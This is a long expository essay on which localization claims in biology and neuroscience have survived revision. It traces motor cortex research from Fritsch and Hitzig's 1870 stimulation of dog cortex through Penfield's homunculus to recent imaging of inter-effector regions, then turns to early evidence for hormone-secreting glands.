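# Localization claims in biology and neuroscience that largely survived revision

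## What a localization claim says and what it means for one to survive

In biology and neuroscience, localization means assigning a function of a system to a particular part of it. A neurologist localizes when she attributes speech to a patch of the frontal lobe, and so does a biochemist who attributes a reaction in yeast to one enzyme. Researchers have made such claims, and argued about them, since at least the early nineteenth century, in fields as different as genetics and vision research.

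Some of the best-known localizations failed. In the early 1800s, Franz Joseph Gall divided the cortex (the brain's outer layer) into separate organs for 27 mental faculties, including wit and love of offspring. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* describes this scheme as a strong form of localisationism. The localizations that have lasted a century or more are worth examining because something about the claims, or the evidence for them, may explain why they held.

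### Decomposition and localization

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat localization as one half of a research strategy. The other half, decomposition, divides a system into parts, or its activity into component operations. For instance, a physiologist studying how yeast turns sugar into alcohol might start by supposing that the process consists of a few simpler reactions that hardly affect one another. Localization then matches each operation to a part that carries it out. Bechtel and Richardson allow that part to be scattered through the system, provided that it really performs the operation.

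Researchers often start without a list of operations and assign a whole activity to a single part. Bechtel and Richardson call this direct localization. Their examples are vision in the rear lobes of the brain, genetic control in the cell nucleus, and a specialized enzyme for a given reaction in the cell. They regard it as a common first guess that seldom survives, but researchers usually keep the part in their revised account. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel 1997) illustrates this with the history of language research. Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex in 1861. Carl Wernicke then split language into several tasks and in 1874 assigned them to different areas. In many fields, researchers later find feedback too, with each part modulating what the others do. A first claim can become much more complicated in this way while the location it identified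 remains part of the explanation.

All of this presupposes parts that a researcher can study one at a time. Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, gave the condition a name: a system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact weakly enough for someone to study them separately over short periods. His illustration, which Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, retells, is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose that every cubicle starts at a different temperature. With cubicles of equal size, the temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate

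dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles i and j. It is large for two adjoining cubicles in the same room, small for two on either side of a room wall, and zero for two that share no wall. Over the first few hours one can ignore the small terms and work out each room alone, and each room settles at its own temperature. Over the following days the rooms slowly even out, and by then one can forget the cubicles and track a single average per room. A biologist who studies one organ for a short time is betting that it resembles a room in this building: its own workings dominate for the moment, and the rest of the body matters only as a slow, averaged influence.

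Brains fit the picture roughly at best. Bechtel points out that the visual system has as many connections running backwards through its supposed stages as forwards, and even more running sideways. But heavily connected regions can still be specialized. In the 1997 paper, Bechtel notes that anatomists have distinguished 32 visual regions in the macaque monkey, with roughly 300 sets of connections between them, about a third of those possible. The regions still differ in whether they process colour, shape or movement.

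Others draw a harsher conclusion. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. *The tip of the iceberg* calls on researchers who study the human brain to embrace anti-localizationism, partly because models of widespread signals suffer less from the field's reliability problems than methods that look for discrete sites. Burnston disagrees in *Getting over Atomism*, arguing that interaction and sensitivity to context rule out only one notion of decomposition, which he calls atomism. This dispute seems hard to settle in the abstract. Bechtel and Richardson think that researchers can find out whether a system is decomposable enough only by assuming that it is and seeing how closely the resulting model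 fits its behaviour.

### Site, function and exclusivity

Someone who localizes a function claims to know where the part is (the site), what it does (the function), and whether anything else does the same job (exclusivity). For example, a householder might believe that the white box on the hall wall (site) switches the boiler on when the house gets cold (function), and that nothing else does (exclusivity). Each of these beliefs can be wrong separately.

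If the box in the hall is left over from an older system and the working thermostat is on the landing, the householder has the site wrong but is right that a single device starts the boiler in the cold. If the hall box is the boiler's only control but contains a timer that starts the boiler at six every morning whatever the weather, the householder is right about the site and right that no other device shares the work, but wrong about the function. If the box is a thermostat but a frost sensor inside the boiler also starts it on the coldest nights, the householder is wrong only about exclusivity.

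Exclusivity means that only one part performs a given function. It differs from what *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function* (2016) calls absolutism and criticizes, the view that each part of the brain should have only one function. A hall thermostat that also displays the time would be a counterexample to absolutism but not to exclusivity. The difference matters because most studies could not detect a part's second function. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* observes that researchers typically start with a mental operation and look for the region that goes with it, and seldom start with a region and ask what it does.

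### Six kinds of evidence

Ablation, or lesioning, means removing or disabling a part to see what the system can no longer do. It can show that the system needs the part for a function, at least under the conditions of the test. It misleads when the loss has an indirect cause and the experimenter infers the part's function directly from the deficit. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory, in which removing a resistor may make a radio hum, but that does not make the resistor a hum suppressor. Indirect causes are harder to spot in living things. Bernard (2020), in *Optogenetics*, notes that an animal without a certain gene may develop an abnormal brain, which may account for its changed behaviour. Even a brief, local intervention can have distant effects. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing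 one small patch of cortex with light produced a mixture of responses farther out in the network.

Stimulation means activating a part artificially to see what it produces, as Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig did in 1870 when they applied a mild current to the cortex of dogs. It can show that activity in the part is enough to produce a behaviour, sometimes where ablation finds no effect. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes one such case, the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that several studies had found unnecessary for retrieving memories, although activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. Stimulation can mislead because activating a part artificially may change a behaviour that the part does not normally control. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* calls this mistake the "fallacy of the converse". Manipulating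 a circuit that controls aggression will alter aggression, but a change in aggression after a circuit is manipulated does not prove that the circuit controls it. The same error can occur in ablation studies.

Rescue means restoring a lost function by returning the missing part or its product. It can show that the missing part, rather than some accident of the procedure, caused the loss. For example, *Genome-wide screen identifies new set of genes for improved heterologous laccase expression* reports that when researchers put the gene *SCJ1* back into yeast that lacked it, the cells' output of an enzyme returned almost to normal. Rescue misleads when a substitute restores the function, which is not rare. *Patterns of Evolutionary Conservation of Essential Genes Correlate with Their Compensability* reports that bacteria could live without each of four essential genes once they had a strongly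 active copy of some other gene.

van Leeuwen, Pons and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes*, measured how often yeast can manage something similar. They deleted 728 genes, one per strain, without which yeast normally dies, and kept the cells alive with a heat-sensitive copy of the missing gene. They grew the cells at temperatures where that copy barely worked, so that only cells with a helpful mutation elsewhere multiplied quickly, and then took the copy away. For 124 of the genes, or 17%, some cells lived on. Recovery of that kind is a poor guide to which part normally does the work.

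A neighbour control applies the same intervention to an adjacent or similar part, which can show that an effect is specific to one site. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes an experiment in which electrically stimulating one auditory area biased monkeys' decisions about sounds, but stimulating another did not.

*Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) shows why a localization claim needs to be compared with results from randomized locations. Lesion network mapping looks up what the damaged places in patients' brains connect to in healthy people, then combines the results into a map of the network behind a disorder. Van den Heuvel and colleagues showed that this amounts to adding up rows from one fixed table of connections, so damage in almost any collection of places leads to much the same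 map. They took lesions linked to a disrupted sense of agency and randomized their locations 1,000 times. The resulting maps correlated with the real map at a median of 0.75 under one method of randomizing and 0.84 under another.

Researchers also misread neighbour controls when they treat contrasting deficits as proof of fully separate mechanisms. Bechtel cites simulations in which damage to a single artificial network could impair either of two skills and spare the other. He adds, reasonably, that this happens because different portions of the network do different things, so the contrast is still evidence of some division of labour.

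Recording means measuring a part's activity while the system runs. It can show that the part is active when the function occurs, but *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* stresses that a coincidence in time cannot establish that the activity underlies the function. For example, someone who only listened to a timer that clicks at six on cold mornings could easily mistake it for a thermostat.

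Anatomical tracing follows the physical connections between parts. It can show which parts could influence one another, but it misleads researchers who assume that every connection matters to the function in question, or that only those with an obvious role do. Bechtel notes that accounts of brain function often neglect the backward and sideways connections because nobody is sure what they contribute.

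### What counts as survival

A localization claim survives revision if researchers still accept its site and a recognizable version of its function, even if they have redescribed the function or dropped the claim of exclusivity. The word "recognizable" needs limits, because a sympathetic historian can find a version of the original function in almost any later account.

A localization claim survives only if researchers still assign the function to the part that the original proponents named, or to a piece of it. They may redraw the part's borders. The claim fails if the effect came from another structure that the first experimenters damaged or stimulated along with the named one, even if the two are close together. It also fails if so many parts share the function that the named one contributes no more than its neighbours.

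For the claimed function to survive, the newer description has to explain the original observation by what the part normally does. Suppose an engineer says that the hall box does not "keep the house warm" but closes a circuit whenever the air falls below 19 degrees. The claim survives, because the new description explains why the house went cold when the box was out of action. The same claim about the timer fails, because the timer never responded to cold, even though the house would go cold without it. The claim that the resistor in Gregory's radio suppresses hum fails for a similar reason. A defender cannot rescue a claim by saying only that the part "is involved in" the function, since the heart is also involved in speech in the sense that nobody can talk for long without one.

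Losing exclusivity weakens a claim much less than an error about site or function does. Even with the frost sensor, the hall thermostat keeps its site and function, so the householder's belief survives in amended form. A direct localization that researchers later break into steps also survives, as long as the named part keeps one of those steps. Bechtel and Richardson distinguish false localization, where a system has separable components but researchers have misidentified them or their jobs, from the more radical case where a system has hardly any separable components. In either case, a claim fails if the site is wrong or the function has to be revised beyond recognition.

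A localization claim has to be judged as its proponents first stated it, because a version that later writers have softened will pass almost any test. The continued use of a name in textbooks is not evidence that the claim survived. If researchers still disagree about the site or the function, the question is open and the claim does not count as having survived.

Even a strict standard leaves a problem of selection. Bechtel and Richardson warn that historians can pick cases for supporting a favoured theme, and anyone who collects only the claims that survived will find many features they share. A marker is a feature of the evidence, visible at the time, that may indicate whether a localization will last. A feature is useful as a marker only if the claims that failed tended to lack it.

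## The motor cortex, from Fritsch and Hitzig to current maps

The motor cortex is the strip of cortex where a weak electric current can make particular muscles contract. In people it lies just in front of the central sulcus, a deep groove running down the side of each hemisphere. Fritsch and Hitzig, two Berlin physicians, found it in their 1870 experiments on dogs. Researchers still use versions of their method and disagree about what the region contributes to movement.

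### The dogs of 1870

Before these experiments, almost all physiologists believed that no artificial stimulus could excite the cerebral hemispheres. Hitzig's *Untersuchungen über das Gehirn* (1874), a collection that reprints the 1870 paper, lists their evidence. François Longet had cut into the hemispheres of dogs and rabbits, burned them with potash and nitric acid, and sent currents through them in all directions without producing a twitch. Pierre Flourens had removed the hemispheres slice by slice, mostly in birds. Perception and will seemed to fade evenly whichever side he started from, so he concluded that the hemispheres act as a whole and that no faculty has its own location within them.

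Hitzig began to doubt this when he found that sending a current through the back of a person's head made their eyes move. He and Fritsch then opened the skulls of dogs, cut away the tough membrane underneath, and touched the cortex with two fine platinum wires, usually 2 to 3 millimetres apart. In most trials they used a current just strong enough to feel on the tongue.

Stimulating the front part of the surface moved muscles on the opposite side of the body, while stimulating the back part did nothing, even with the full strength of a ten-cell battery. At the weakest effective current, Fritsch and Hitzig found separate small points for the neck, for extending the foreleg, for bending and rotating it, for the hind leg and for the face. Shifting the wires slightly could make a leg bend instead of stretch, and raising the current made other muscles contract too. The points were so consistently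 placed that the two men repeatedly found the one they wanted through a single small hole in the skull. They suspected that earlier experimenters had opened the skull further back, where drilling is convenient, and had not tried other areas because they believed all cortex to be equivalent.

Fritsch and Hitzig also cut out the cortical point for the right forepaw in two dogs. Both dogs could still use the leg, but they placed the paw clumsily, let it slide away, and sometimes stood on the back of it without seeming to notice. In 1874 Hitzig added that damage to some patches of cortex weakens a limb while damage to others has no visible effect on movement, which contradicts Flourens's view.

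Fritsch and Hitzig concluded that nearly half the nerve tissue of the hemispheres is directly related to muscular movement and that another part is not. *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity* quotes their paper's closing claim that individual mental functions, "probably all", depend on circumscribed centres in the cortex. Nothing in their experiments on dogs supported this broader claim, and this section concerns the narrower one about movement. Hitzig was more careful about the points they stimulated. At the weakest effective current, only the spot under his pinhead-sized electrode responded. He noted that if this made the spot a centre, an electrode the size of one cell would make that cell the true centre. He thought this absurd and supposed instead that many small fields of cortex cooperate in each task.

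### Did the current reach something deeper?

Brain tissue conducts electricity, so a current applied at the surface also flows below it. If deeper structures had produced the movements, Fritsch and Hitzig would have identified the wrong site.

Two French physiologists, Carville and Duret, pressed this objection in 1874. They inserted platinum needles into animals' brains, connected them to a sensitive galvanometer, and stimulated the cortex. The galvanometer registered current even when the needles were several inches from the electrodes. Carville and Duret concluded that the cortex is not excitable and that the current instead acts on the corpora striata (large clusters of nerve cells inside each hemisphere) and the fibre bundles beneath them. Eugene Dupuy had reached much the same view a year earlier. He reported that stimulating any point on the cortex could produce contractions, usually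 in the opposite foreleg. A frog's leg also twitched when he laid its nerve on the brain far from the electrodes.

Hitzig was annoyed, with some reason, because he and Fritsch had assumed from the start that current would spread, and their 1870 paper already gave several arguments that the spread did not matter. The nerves that move the eye lie much closer to the electrodes than those that move a leg, but the eyes stayed still. They also insulated needles with gum, leaving only the tips bare, and pushed them into the back of the brain. Even far stronger currents had no effect until the tips reached the fibre bundles at the base, several centimetres down, when the dog leapt violently. In the front of the brain, pushing the needles deeper made different muscles contract, whereas current leaking down to the corpus striatum should simply have strengthened the original twitch.

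These arguments are good but indirect. James Putnam, a lecturer at Harvard, tested the objection more directly in *Contribution to the Physiology of the Cortex Cerebri* (1874). He granted that current spreads, but said the question was whether one could excite the cortex strongly enough to cause movement without also exciting the deeper structures strongly enough to cause it. In three dogs, he found a point that produced a definite movement and the weakest current that worked there. He then sliced under the point, leaving a flap of cortex he estimated to be 1 to 2 millimetres thick, and stimulated it again with the flap in place.

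Putnam stimulated the brain with an induction coil, in which a primary coil induces a current in a secondary one. The current weakens as the two coils are moved apart. In the experiment he reported most fully, on 6 June 1874, stimulating the chosen point closed the dog's left eye.

| Where Putnam applied the electrodes | Coil distance | Left eye |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex before the cut | 14.8 cm | Closed firmly |
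| Top of the flap, left in place | 14.8 cm | No movement |
| Surface under the flap | 14.8 cm | No movement |
| Surface under the flap | 12.8 cm | Closed firmly |
| Top of the replaced flap, four trials | 12.9 cm | No movement in three, possibly a slight closure in one |
| Surface under the flap, three trials in between | 12.9 cm | Closed each time, less strongly at the end |

Cutting the flap abolished the response to surface stimulation, even though the replaced tissue was still wet and could conduct current to the structures below. A stronger current than the original did not reliably restore the response. If the movement had come from structures far below, neither freeing a millimetre of cortex nor moving the electrodes a millimetre closer should have made much difference. Stimulating the surface had worked before because of its living connections with the tissue underneath. Putnam obtained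 the same pattern with three other movements, and later learned that a researcher named Braun had used essentially the same method with the same result.

In Putnam's experiment, a film of blood under the flap could have diverted part of the current, although his stronger setting allowed some margin for that. More importantly, he could not tell which elements near the surface the current excited. They might have been nerve cells in the grey matter or the fibres that run down from them, and a flap only a millimetre thick may have left the deeper layers of cortex in place. The response from beneath the flap suggests that whatever carries the signal downwards can be excited directly, at a slightly higher current. *New York Academy of Medicine*, a medical society report, describes a consistent result from Dupuy, who destroyed the convolutions with a cautery and a month later still got movements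 by stimulating the scar. In 1878 a lecturer in Chicago, whose talk appeared as *On Dr. Brown-Séquard and His Recent Lectures*, said that localization had "clearly emerged" from such work, but still wrote of exciting the cortex "or" the fibres within or just beneath it.

Putnam also did not address whether a dog uses this piece of cortex when it walks or blinks. Only removing it could help answer that question, and removals gave contradictory results.

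### Goltz's dog and Ferrier's monkey

Friedrich Goltz of Strassburg removed large parts of the cortex from dogs and found no lasting paralysis. David Ferrier, a Scottish neurologist who had repeated the stimulation experiments in many species, removed small parts from monkeys and found severe paralysis. Each brought an animal to the International Medical Congress in London in August 1881, as Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) recount in *A robust role for motor cortex*. Goltz's dog walked about and avoided obstacles, though it showed no fear at the crack of a whip and ignored tobacco smoke blown in its face. Ferrier's monkey, which had lost the motor cortex on one side, looked like a human stroke patient, with the opposite side of its body paralysed.

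Examiners then killed both animals and removed their brains. Ferrier's lesion was confined to the motor cortex, as he had said. Goltz's was smaller than people had expected, especially on the left. The congress treated this as a victory for Ferrier. Goltz's dog may have been able to walk because he had left enough of its motor cortex behind.

That explanation turned out to be inadequate. The English physiologist Charles Sherrington spent years examining the spinal cords of Goltz's dogs, tracing degeneration in the corticospinal tract, the bundle of nerve fibres that runs from the cortex, including the motor cortex, to the spinal cord. Dogs in which the tract had degenerated completely or almost completely on both sides could still run, leap and turn. The only defect he noticed was some clumsiness in fine movements, much like the misplaced paws Fritsch and Hitzig had described in 1870.

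The two animals differed mainly because they belonged to different species, as Ferrier had warned. In monkeys and people, some corticospinal fibres end directly on the nerve cells that control the hand muscles. In dogs, cats and rats, they mostly end on intermediate cells in the spinal cord, which also receive other input. Many mammals also have a substantial second pathway from the brainstem, the rubrospinal tract, which may compensate when the corticospinal tract is lost, but this pathway is much reduced in humans. A stroke in the motor cortex therefore leaves a person with lasting weakness or paralysis, while a dog with a comparable injury can still move using its brainstem and spinal cord.

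Even in primates, removing motor cortex causes a narrower loss than Ferrier's monkey suggested. In 1917 Leyton and Sherrington reported removing the whole arm area in apes. The animals at first lost control of the arm, then recovered most of their skilled actions, including peeling a banana. To find the cortex that had taken over, Leyton and Sherrington stimulated the tissue around the wound and the motor cortex of the other hemisphere, but the recovered arm did not move. Removing those areas too made the arm no worse, so the recovery evidently depended on something outside the motor cortex. Glees and Cole later found that in monkeys with much smaller wounds, stimulating neighbouring cortex did move the affected fingers, and removing it brought the weakness back. The results are compatible if nearby cortex can take over from a small missing piece but not from a whole arm area.

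Lawrence and Kuypers cut the corticospinal tract on both sides in monkeys and tested them on a board with food in holes of different sizes. The monkeys could no longer pinch the food out between finger and thumb, so they scooped at it with the whole hand. They were somewhat slow but otherwise moved much as before. In primates, then, the tract seems to add speed, agility and separate control of the fingers to movements that older parts of the brain can already produce.

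The role of motor cortex is less clear in animals without dexterous fingers. Lopes and colleagues suspected that laboratory tasks were too predictable to show it, so they built an obstacle course for rats with raised steps that could be made unstable without warning. They injected eleven rats with a toxin that destroyed tissue in the forelimb motor cortex on both sides, and used eleven others as controls. On stable steps the two groups did equally well, and by the last training session the injured rats crossed in 4.4 seconds on average and the controls in 4.6. But the injured rats were clearly impaired when a step collapsed unexpectedly. Lopes and colleagues propose that motor cortex makes movement robust by producing quick, suitable responses to unexpected events. This could plausibly explain Goltz's dog too, since crossing a lecture room presents few surprises. But the sample was small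 and the lesions varied a lot in size (five were large and six were small), so the idea is best treated as a promising hypothesis.

### Muscles or movements

Even people who agreed on where the motor cortex was disagreed about what its points represented. In *Muscles or Movements?*, Ward traces this argument from 1873 to the 1950s. The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, who had inferred a motor role for the cortex from the way epileptic convulsions spread through the body, maintained that nervous centres represent complex movements and never muscles as such. He imagined a centre governing a region with three muscles. It might represent seven movements, each using all three muscles in a different way, so that no part of the centre was devoted to any one muscle.

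Experimenters who used electrodes tended towards the opposite view. Sherrington stimulated the cortex of apes with the weakest current that had a visible effect and saw fragments of movement. He thought the motor cortex assembled useful movements from small parts. In 1943 the neurologist F. M. R. Walshe pointed out that this evidence could not settle the matter, because a brief pulse of current would produce the same twitch whether the cortex builds movements from fragments or stores them whole and the pulse evokes only a piece of one.

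From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield used the method on people, stimulating the exposed cortex of patients during operations. He got movements from about half the sites, mostly of the foot, hand and mouth. He summarized the results in a drawing known as the homunculus, a distorted human figure stretched along the strip with its toes at the top of the brain and its tongue near the bottom. Penfield knew that the areas for different body parts overlapped heavily, and he called the drawing "an aid to memory" and a cartoon in which scientific accuracy was impossible, but textbooks presented it as a continuous map of the body.

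For most of the twentieth century, researchers stimulated motor cortex in bursts of 50 milliseconds or less, because they wanted to trace the path down to the muscles without letting activity spread through the brain. Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002), in *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, stimulated sites in two monkeys for half a second, roughly the duration of a reach. At one site, the monkey's hand closed as if gripping something, turned towards the face and moved to the mouth, which opened. This happened on every trial, wherever the hand started. At 279 of 324 sites (86%), stimulation moved some part of the body to a repeatable final posture. Stimulating for only 100 milliseconds cut the hand-to-mouth movement off partway, which supports Walshe's suggestion that twitches may be pieces of larger movements.

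An arm pulled by fixed muscle tensions will settle in the same place from any start, so Graziano and colleagues tested whether the current simply tightened a fixed set of muscles. They recorded from the upper arm while stimulating one site, and found that the muscles activated depended on the arm's position. Stimulation activated the biceps, which bends the elbow, when the elbow was held straight, and the triceps, which straightens it, when it was held bent. However, the movements lacked the flexibility of real actions. When the experimenters put an obstacle in the way, the hand ran into it and kept pressing until the current stopped.

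Paul Cheney's group reproduced many of these effects but interpreted them differently. They argue that prolonged current forces activity on groups of neurons that do not normally work together, which they call "neural hijacking", and that the resulting posture is an accident of which muscles happen to contract. In *Ethological Action Maps* (2016), Graziano concedes that this is probably part of the explanation. His better evidence comes from experiments that do not rely on evoking movements. Chemically inhibiting a zone for defensive movements suppressed a monkey's own defensive movements. In rats, temporarily shutting down a reaching zone or a grasping zone impaired the corresponding action while the animals gathered food, even though both actions use muscles of the same limb. Zones for whole actions therefore appear to be real, although the half-second movements may make them look more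 neatly organized than they are. Graziano thinks these zones coexist with the body map. He describes the motor cortex as a compromise between two layouts, one by body part and one by type of action, that have to fit on the same flat sheet.

### The interrupted homunculus

Brain scanning has since changed the human map in a way few people expected. In *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Most fMRI studies average brief scans of many people, which blurs small regions. These researchers instead collected between 172 and 1,813 minutes of resting scans from each intensively studied participant. They then looked for places along the motor strip whose activity rose and fell together while a person lay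 still.

Gordon and colleagues found the expected areas for foot, hand and mouth. They also found three other regions in each hemisphere, between and below those areas. These regions were strongly correlated in activity with one another and with a network involved in planning and controlling actions. The researchers call them inter-effector regions (an effector is a body part that carries out a movement). The pattern appeared in all seven intensively scanned adults. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they also saw it in group averages from the largest existing imaging projects, including one of 4,000 people and another of 3,928.

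Two participants then each performed 25 movements during about four hours of scanning. Gordon and colleagues found two peaks of activity along the strip for nearly every movement, one on each side of a centre, whereas on Penfield's map each body part should have only one. Fingers lay in the middle of the hand area, for example, with wrist, elbow and shoulder in rings around them. The inter-effector regions, where the rings meet, responded to many kinds of movement. In a separate task with hands and feet, these regions were more active while the participants planned a movement than while they made it. Gordon and colleagues propose that the regions belong to a somato-cognitive action network (SCAN), which coordinates the whole body for action while the foot, hand and mouth areas handle precise movements.

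The existence of these regions is well supported, because the pattern recurs in so many people and the cortex there is measurably thinner. Their function is less certain. Resting correlations show only which regions vary together, and the detailed movement data come from two people. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier set of surgical stimulations, they found that stimulating a spot matching the middle inter-effector region had never produced a movement in anyone. This fits a planning role, but it fits many other roles too. Depth electrodes gave more direct support, showing that part of the motor cortex between the foot and hand areas is active during movements of the foot, hand and mouth.

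Sadiq and Waugh (2026) examined movement planning in an August preprint, *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network During Cue*. They analysed scans of 701 healthy adults who saw a three-second cue and then moved a hand, a foot or the tongue for twelve seconds. Averaged over all the movements, activity in the inter-effector regions was 3.4 times as high during the cue as during execution. But participants had to read the cue as well as prepare, and the comparison was with staring at a cross, so the study cannot separate preparation from reading an instruction. The average ratio also overstates the difference for tongue movements, during which activity came fairly close to the cue level (16.9 against 22.7, in arbitrary units). The more secure result may be the familiar finding that the foot, hand and face areas each responded most to their own body part.

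Two other recent studies used different methods and found much the same order within the arm. Kunigk, Schone and colleagues (2025), in *Motor somatotopy impacts imagery strategy success in human intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, recorded from electrodes implanted in the motor cortex of three men with spinal cord injuries while they attempted to move the hand, wrist, elbow and shoulder. Some electrodes picked up activity related to all four, but electrodes nearer the midline recorded more activity for the elbow and shoulder, and those further out recorded more for the hand and wrist. Boyles, Kiatwongwanich and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Multimuscle Cortical Mapping of the Upper Limb*, stimulated the cortex of 19 healthy adults with magnetic pulses through the scalp and recorded from eight arm and hand muscles. The size of the area from which they could activate a given muscle varied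 with the strength of the pulse and whether the person was tensing the arm, but the order of the muscles stayed the same, with the shoulder towards the midline and the hand further out.

This straight line from shoulder to hand seems to contradict Gordon's rings, which put the shoulder on both sides of the hand, but neither study was well placed to detect a second shoulder area. Kunigk and colleagues had no electrodes on the far side of the hand area, and Boyles and colleagues reduced each muscle's map to a single centre, which would hide a second peak. The Boyles result suggests that if a second shoulder area exists, it is weaker or harder to reach than the one nearer the midline, because equal peaks on each side of the hand would have put the shoulder's centre in the same place as the hand's.

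### Maps after amputation

Localization in the motor cortex would be much less interesting if the area assigned to each body part changed whenever the body did. For decades, most neuroscientists believed that such changes occur, and that when a person loses a hand, the neighbouring face area spreads into the former hand area. The studies behind this belief examined people only after amputation.

Schone and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, followed three adults who were about to lose a hand. The participants moved their fingers and pursed their lips in an fMRI scanner before the operation. Three and six months afterwards, they pursed their lips again and tried to move the fingers of the missing hand. One was scanned again after 18 months and another after five years. Brain activity when they tried to move the missing hand closely matched the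 activity recorded when they moved it before amputation, and the lip area had not spread into the hand area. According to the University of Cambridge, the maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost an upper limb an average of 23.5 years earlier.

The researchers have a persuasive explanation for the older findings. Areas for different body parts overlap, so lip movements produce a little activity in hand cortex in everyone. Earlier studies assigned each spot to whichever remaining body part activated it most. Since nobody could stimulate the missing hand, those studies labeled hand cortex as lip cortex.

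The study included only three people and covered sensory as well as motor cortex. Still, each person served as their own comparison, which the earlier work lacked, and even one clear case of a preserved hand area counts against the idea that takeover is inevitable. The result concerns only the loss of a limb, and damage to the cortex itself can change the map. When researchers destroyed the reaching zone in rats, the animals relearned how to reach and a new reaching zone appeared elsewhere in the motor cortex.

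### Site, function and exclusivity

The location of the motor cortex has held up. Stimulation alone could hardly have contradicted it, because researchers still define motor cortex as the region where weak currents evoke movement. But the corticospinal tract that leaves this strip of cortex, the paralysis that follows damage to it in people, and recordings from people trying to move all support the same location. The three regions that Gordon and colleagues found lie within the strip, so they complicate its internal layout but don't change its location.

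Fritsch and Hitzig's claim that the motor cortex has a direct relation to muscular movement survives in a recognizable form. Their current produced movement because it set off signals along a route that the cortex normally uses. The account of what those signals add has changed. In primates, they matter most for speed and for separate control of the fingers. In dogs, the species Fritsch and Hitzig studied, they seem to refine movements that lower centres produce, which also explains the clumsy paws of 1870 better than a simple loss of power would. Whether the cortex controls individual muscles, fragments of movement or whole actions remains unsettled, and the best current answer is some mixture.

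The claim that the motor cortex has exclusive control of movement has not survived. Brainstem and spinal circuits can produce most of a dog's movements and many of a monkey's, and no single point in the motor cortex exclusively controls a muscle. This revision affects Fritsch and Hitzig's claims less than those of their successors, who came to attribute all voluntary movement to the motor cortex. In 1874 Hitzig wrote that actions have their roots in sensory areas, and that he would not be surprised if damage there also disturbed movement.

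## Glands and tissues that secrete hormones

A hormone is a substance that some cells release into the blood and that changes what cells elsewhere in the body do. Claims that locate a hormone's source in a particular tissue are easier to test than claims about the motor cortex, whose function can't be tested by moving it to another part of the body. A tissue that acts through the blood can work from almost anywhere, so an experimenter can transplant it, or grind it up and inject the extract.

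The usual argument that a tissue secretes a hormone has three steps. An experimenter removes the tissue, then restores the lost function by grafting the tissue elsewhere in the body or injecting an extract of it. Finally, chemists isolate a substance from the tissue and show that it alone restores the function. After the first step, the loss might be due to a missing secretion or to damaged nerves nearby. A graft with no nerves attached rules out nerve damage, but the tissue might work by clearing a poison from the blood. An extract that restores the function makes that unlikely, and a pure substance that does so rules it out.

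### Cockerels and sheep thyroids

Arnold Berthold, a physiologist in Göttingen, completed the first two steps in 1849. The biographical article *Berthold, Arnold Adolphe* praises his four-page report on six cockerels for its conciseness. A castrated cockerel grows into a capon, with a small comb and little interest in fighting or in hens. *Arnold Adolph Berthold (1803-1861) Testis Transplantation* (Rogol, 2024) describes how Berthold put testes into the abdomens of castrated birds without connecting any blood vessels or nerves. The birds regained the combs and behaviour of ordinary cocks, and Berthold concluded that the testes act on the rest of the body through the blood. Others who repeated the experiment had mixed success. The third step came in 1935, when a laboratory in Amsterdam isolated testosterone from bull testes.

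Work on the thyroid went faster. People whose thyroid has wasted away develop myxoedema, a condition of swollen skin, sluggishness and slow thinking. In 1884 the surgeon Victor Horsley produced it in an ape by removing the gland. In 1891 George Murray, an English physician, injected an extract of fresh sheep thyroid under the skin of a 46-year-old woman with the disease. She lived to 74 (de Leiva-Hidalgo and de Leiva-Pérez, 2022, *I-European research, the cradle of the discovery of the antidiabetic hormone*). Physicians soon found that patients could swallow the extract instead. These treatments worked because the thyroid stores a large supply of its hormone and the hormone survives digestion. Within two years, other physicians were trying extracts of pancreas on diabetic patients, but the pancreatic hormone is a protein that the gut digests.

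### The dog without a pancreas

Claude Bernard, the leading French physiologist of the mid-nineteenth century, rejected the idea that diabetes comes from the pancreas. When he tied the pancreatic ducts in animals, the gland withered, but the animals did not become diabetic.

In Strasbourg in 1889, Joseph von Mering wanted to know how an animal absorbs fat without pancreatic juice. He had tried tying the ducts, but some juice still reached the gut, so his colleague Oskar Minkowski offered to remove the whole pancreas. Neither man was thinking of diabetes. Minkowski recalled in 1928 that the dog kept urinating on the floor and that he scolded the laboratory assistant for not training it. Then, on a hunch, he tested a few drops of the urine and found more than 10% sugar. The story may have been embellished over the years, but Minkowski also operated on three more dogs. Two died after two days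 from tissue death in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, but both already had sugar in their urine. The last survived and had persistent diabetes from the second day.

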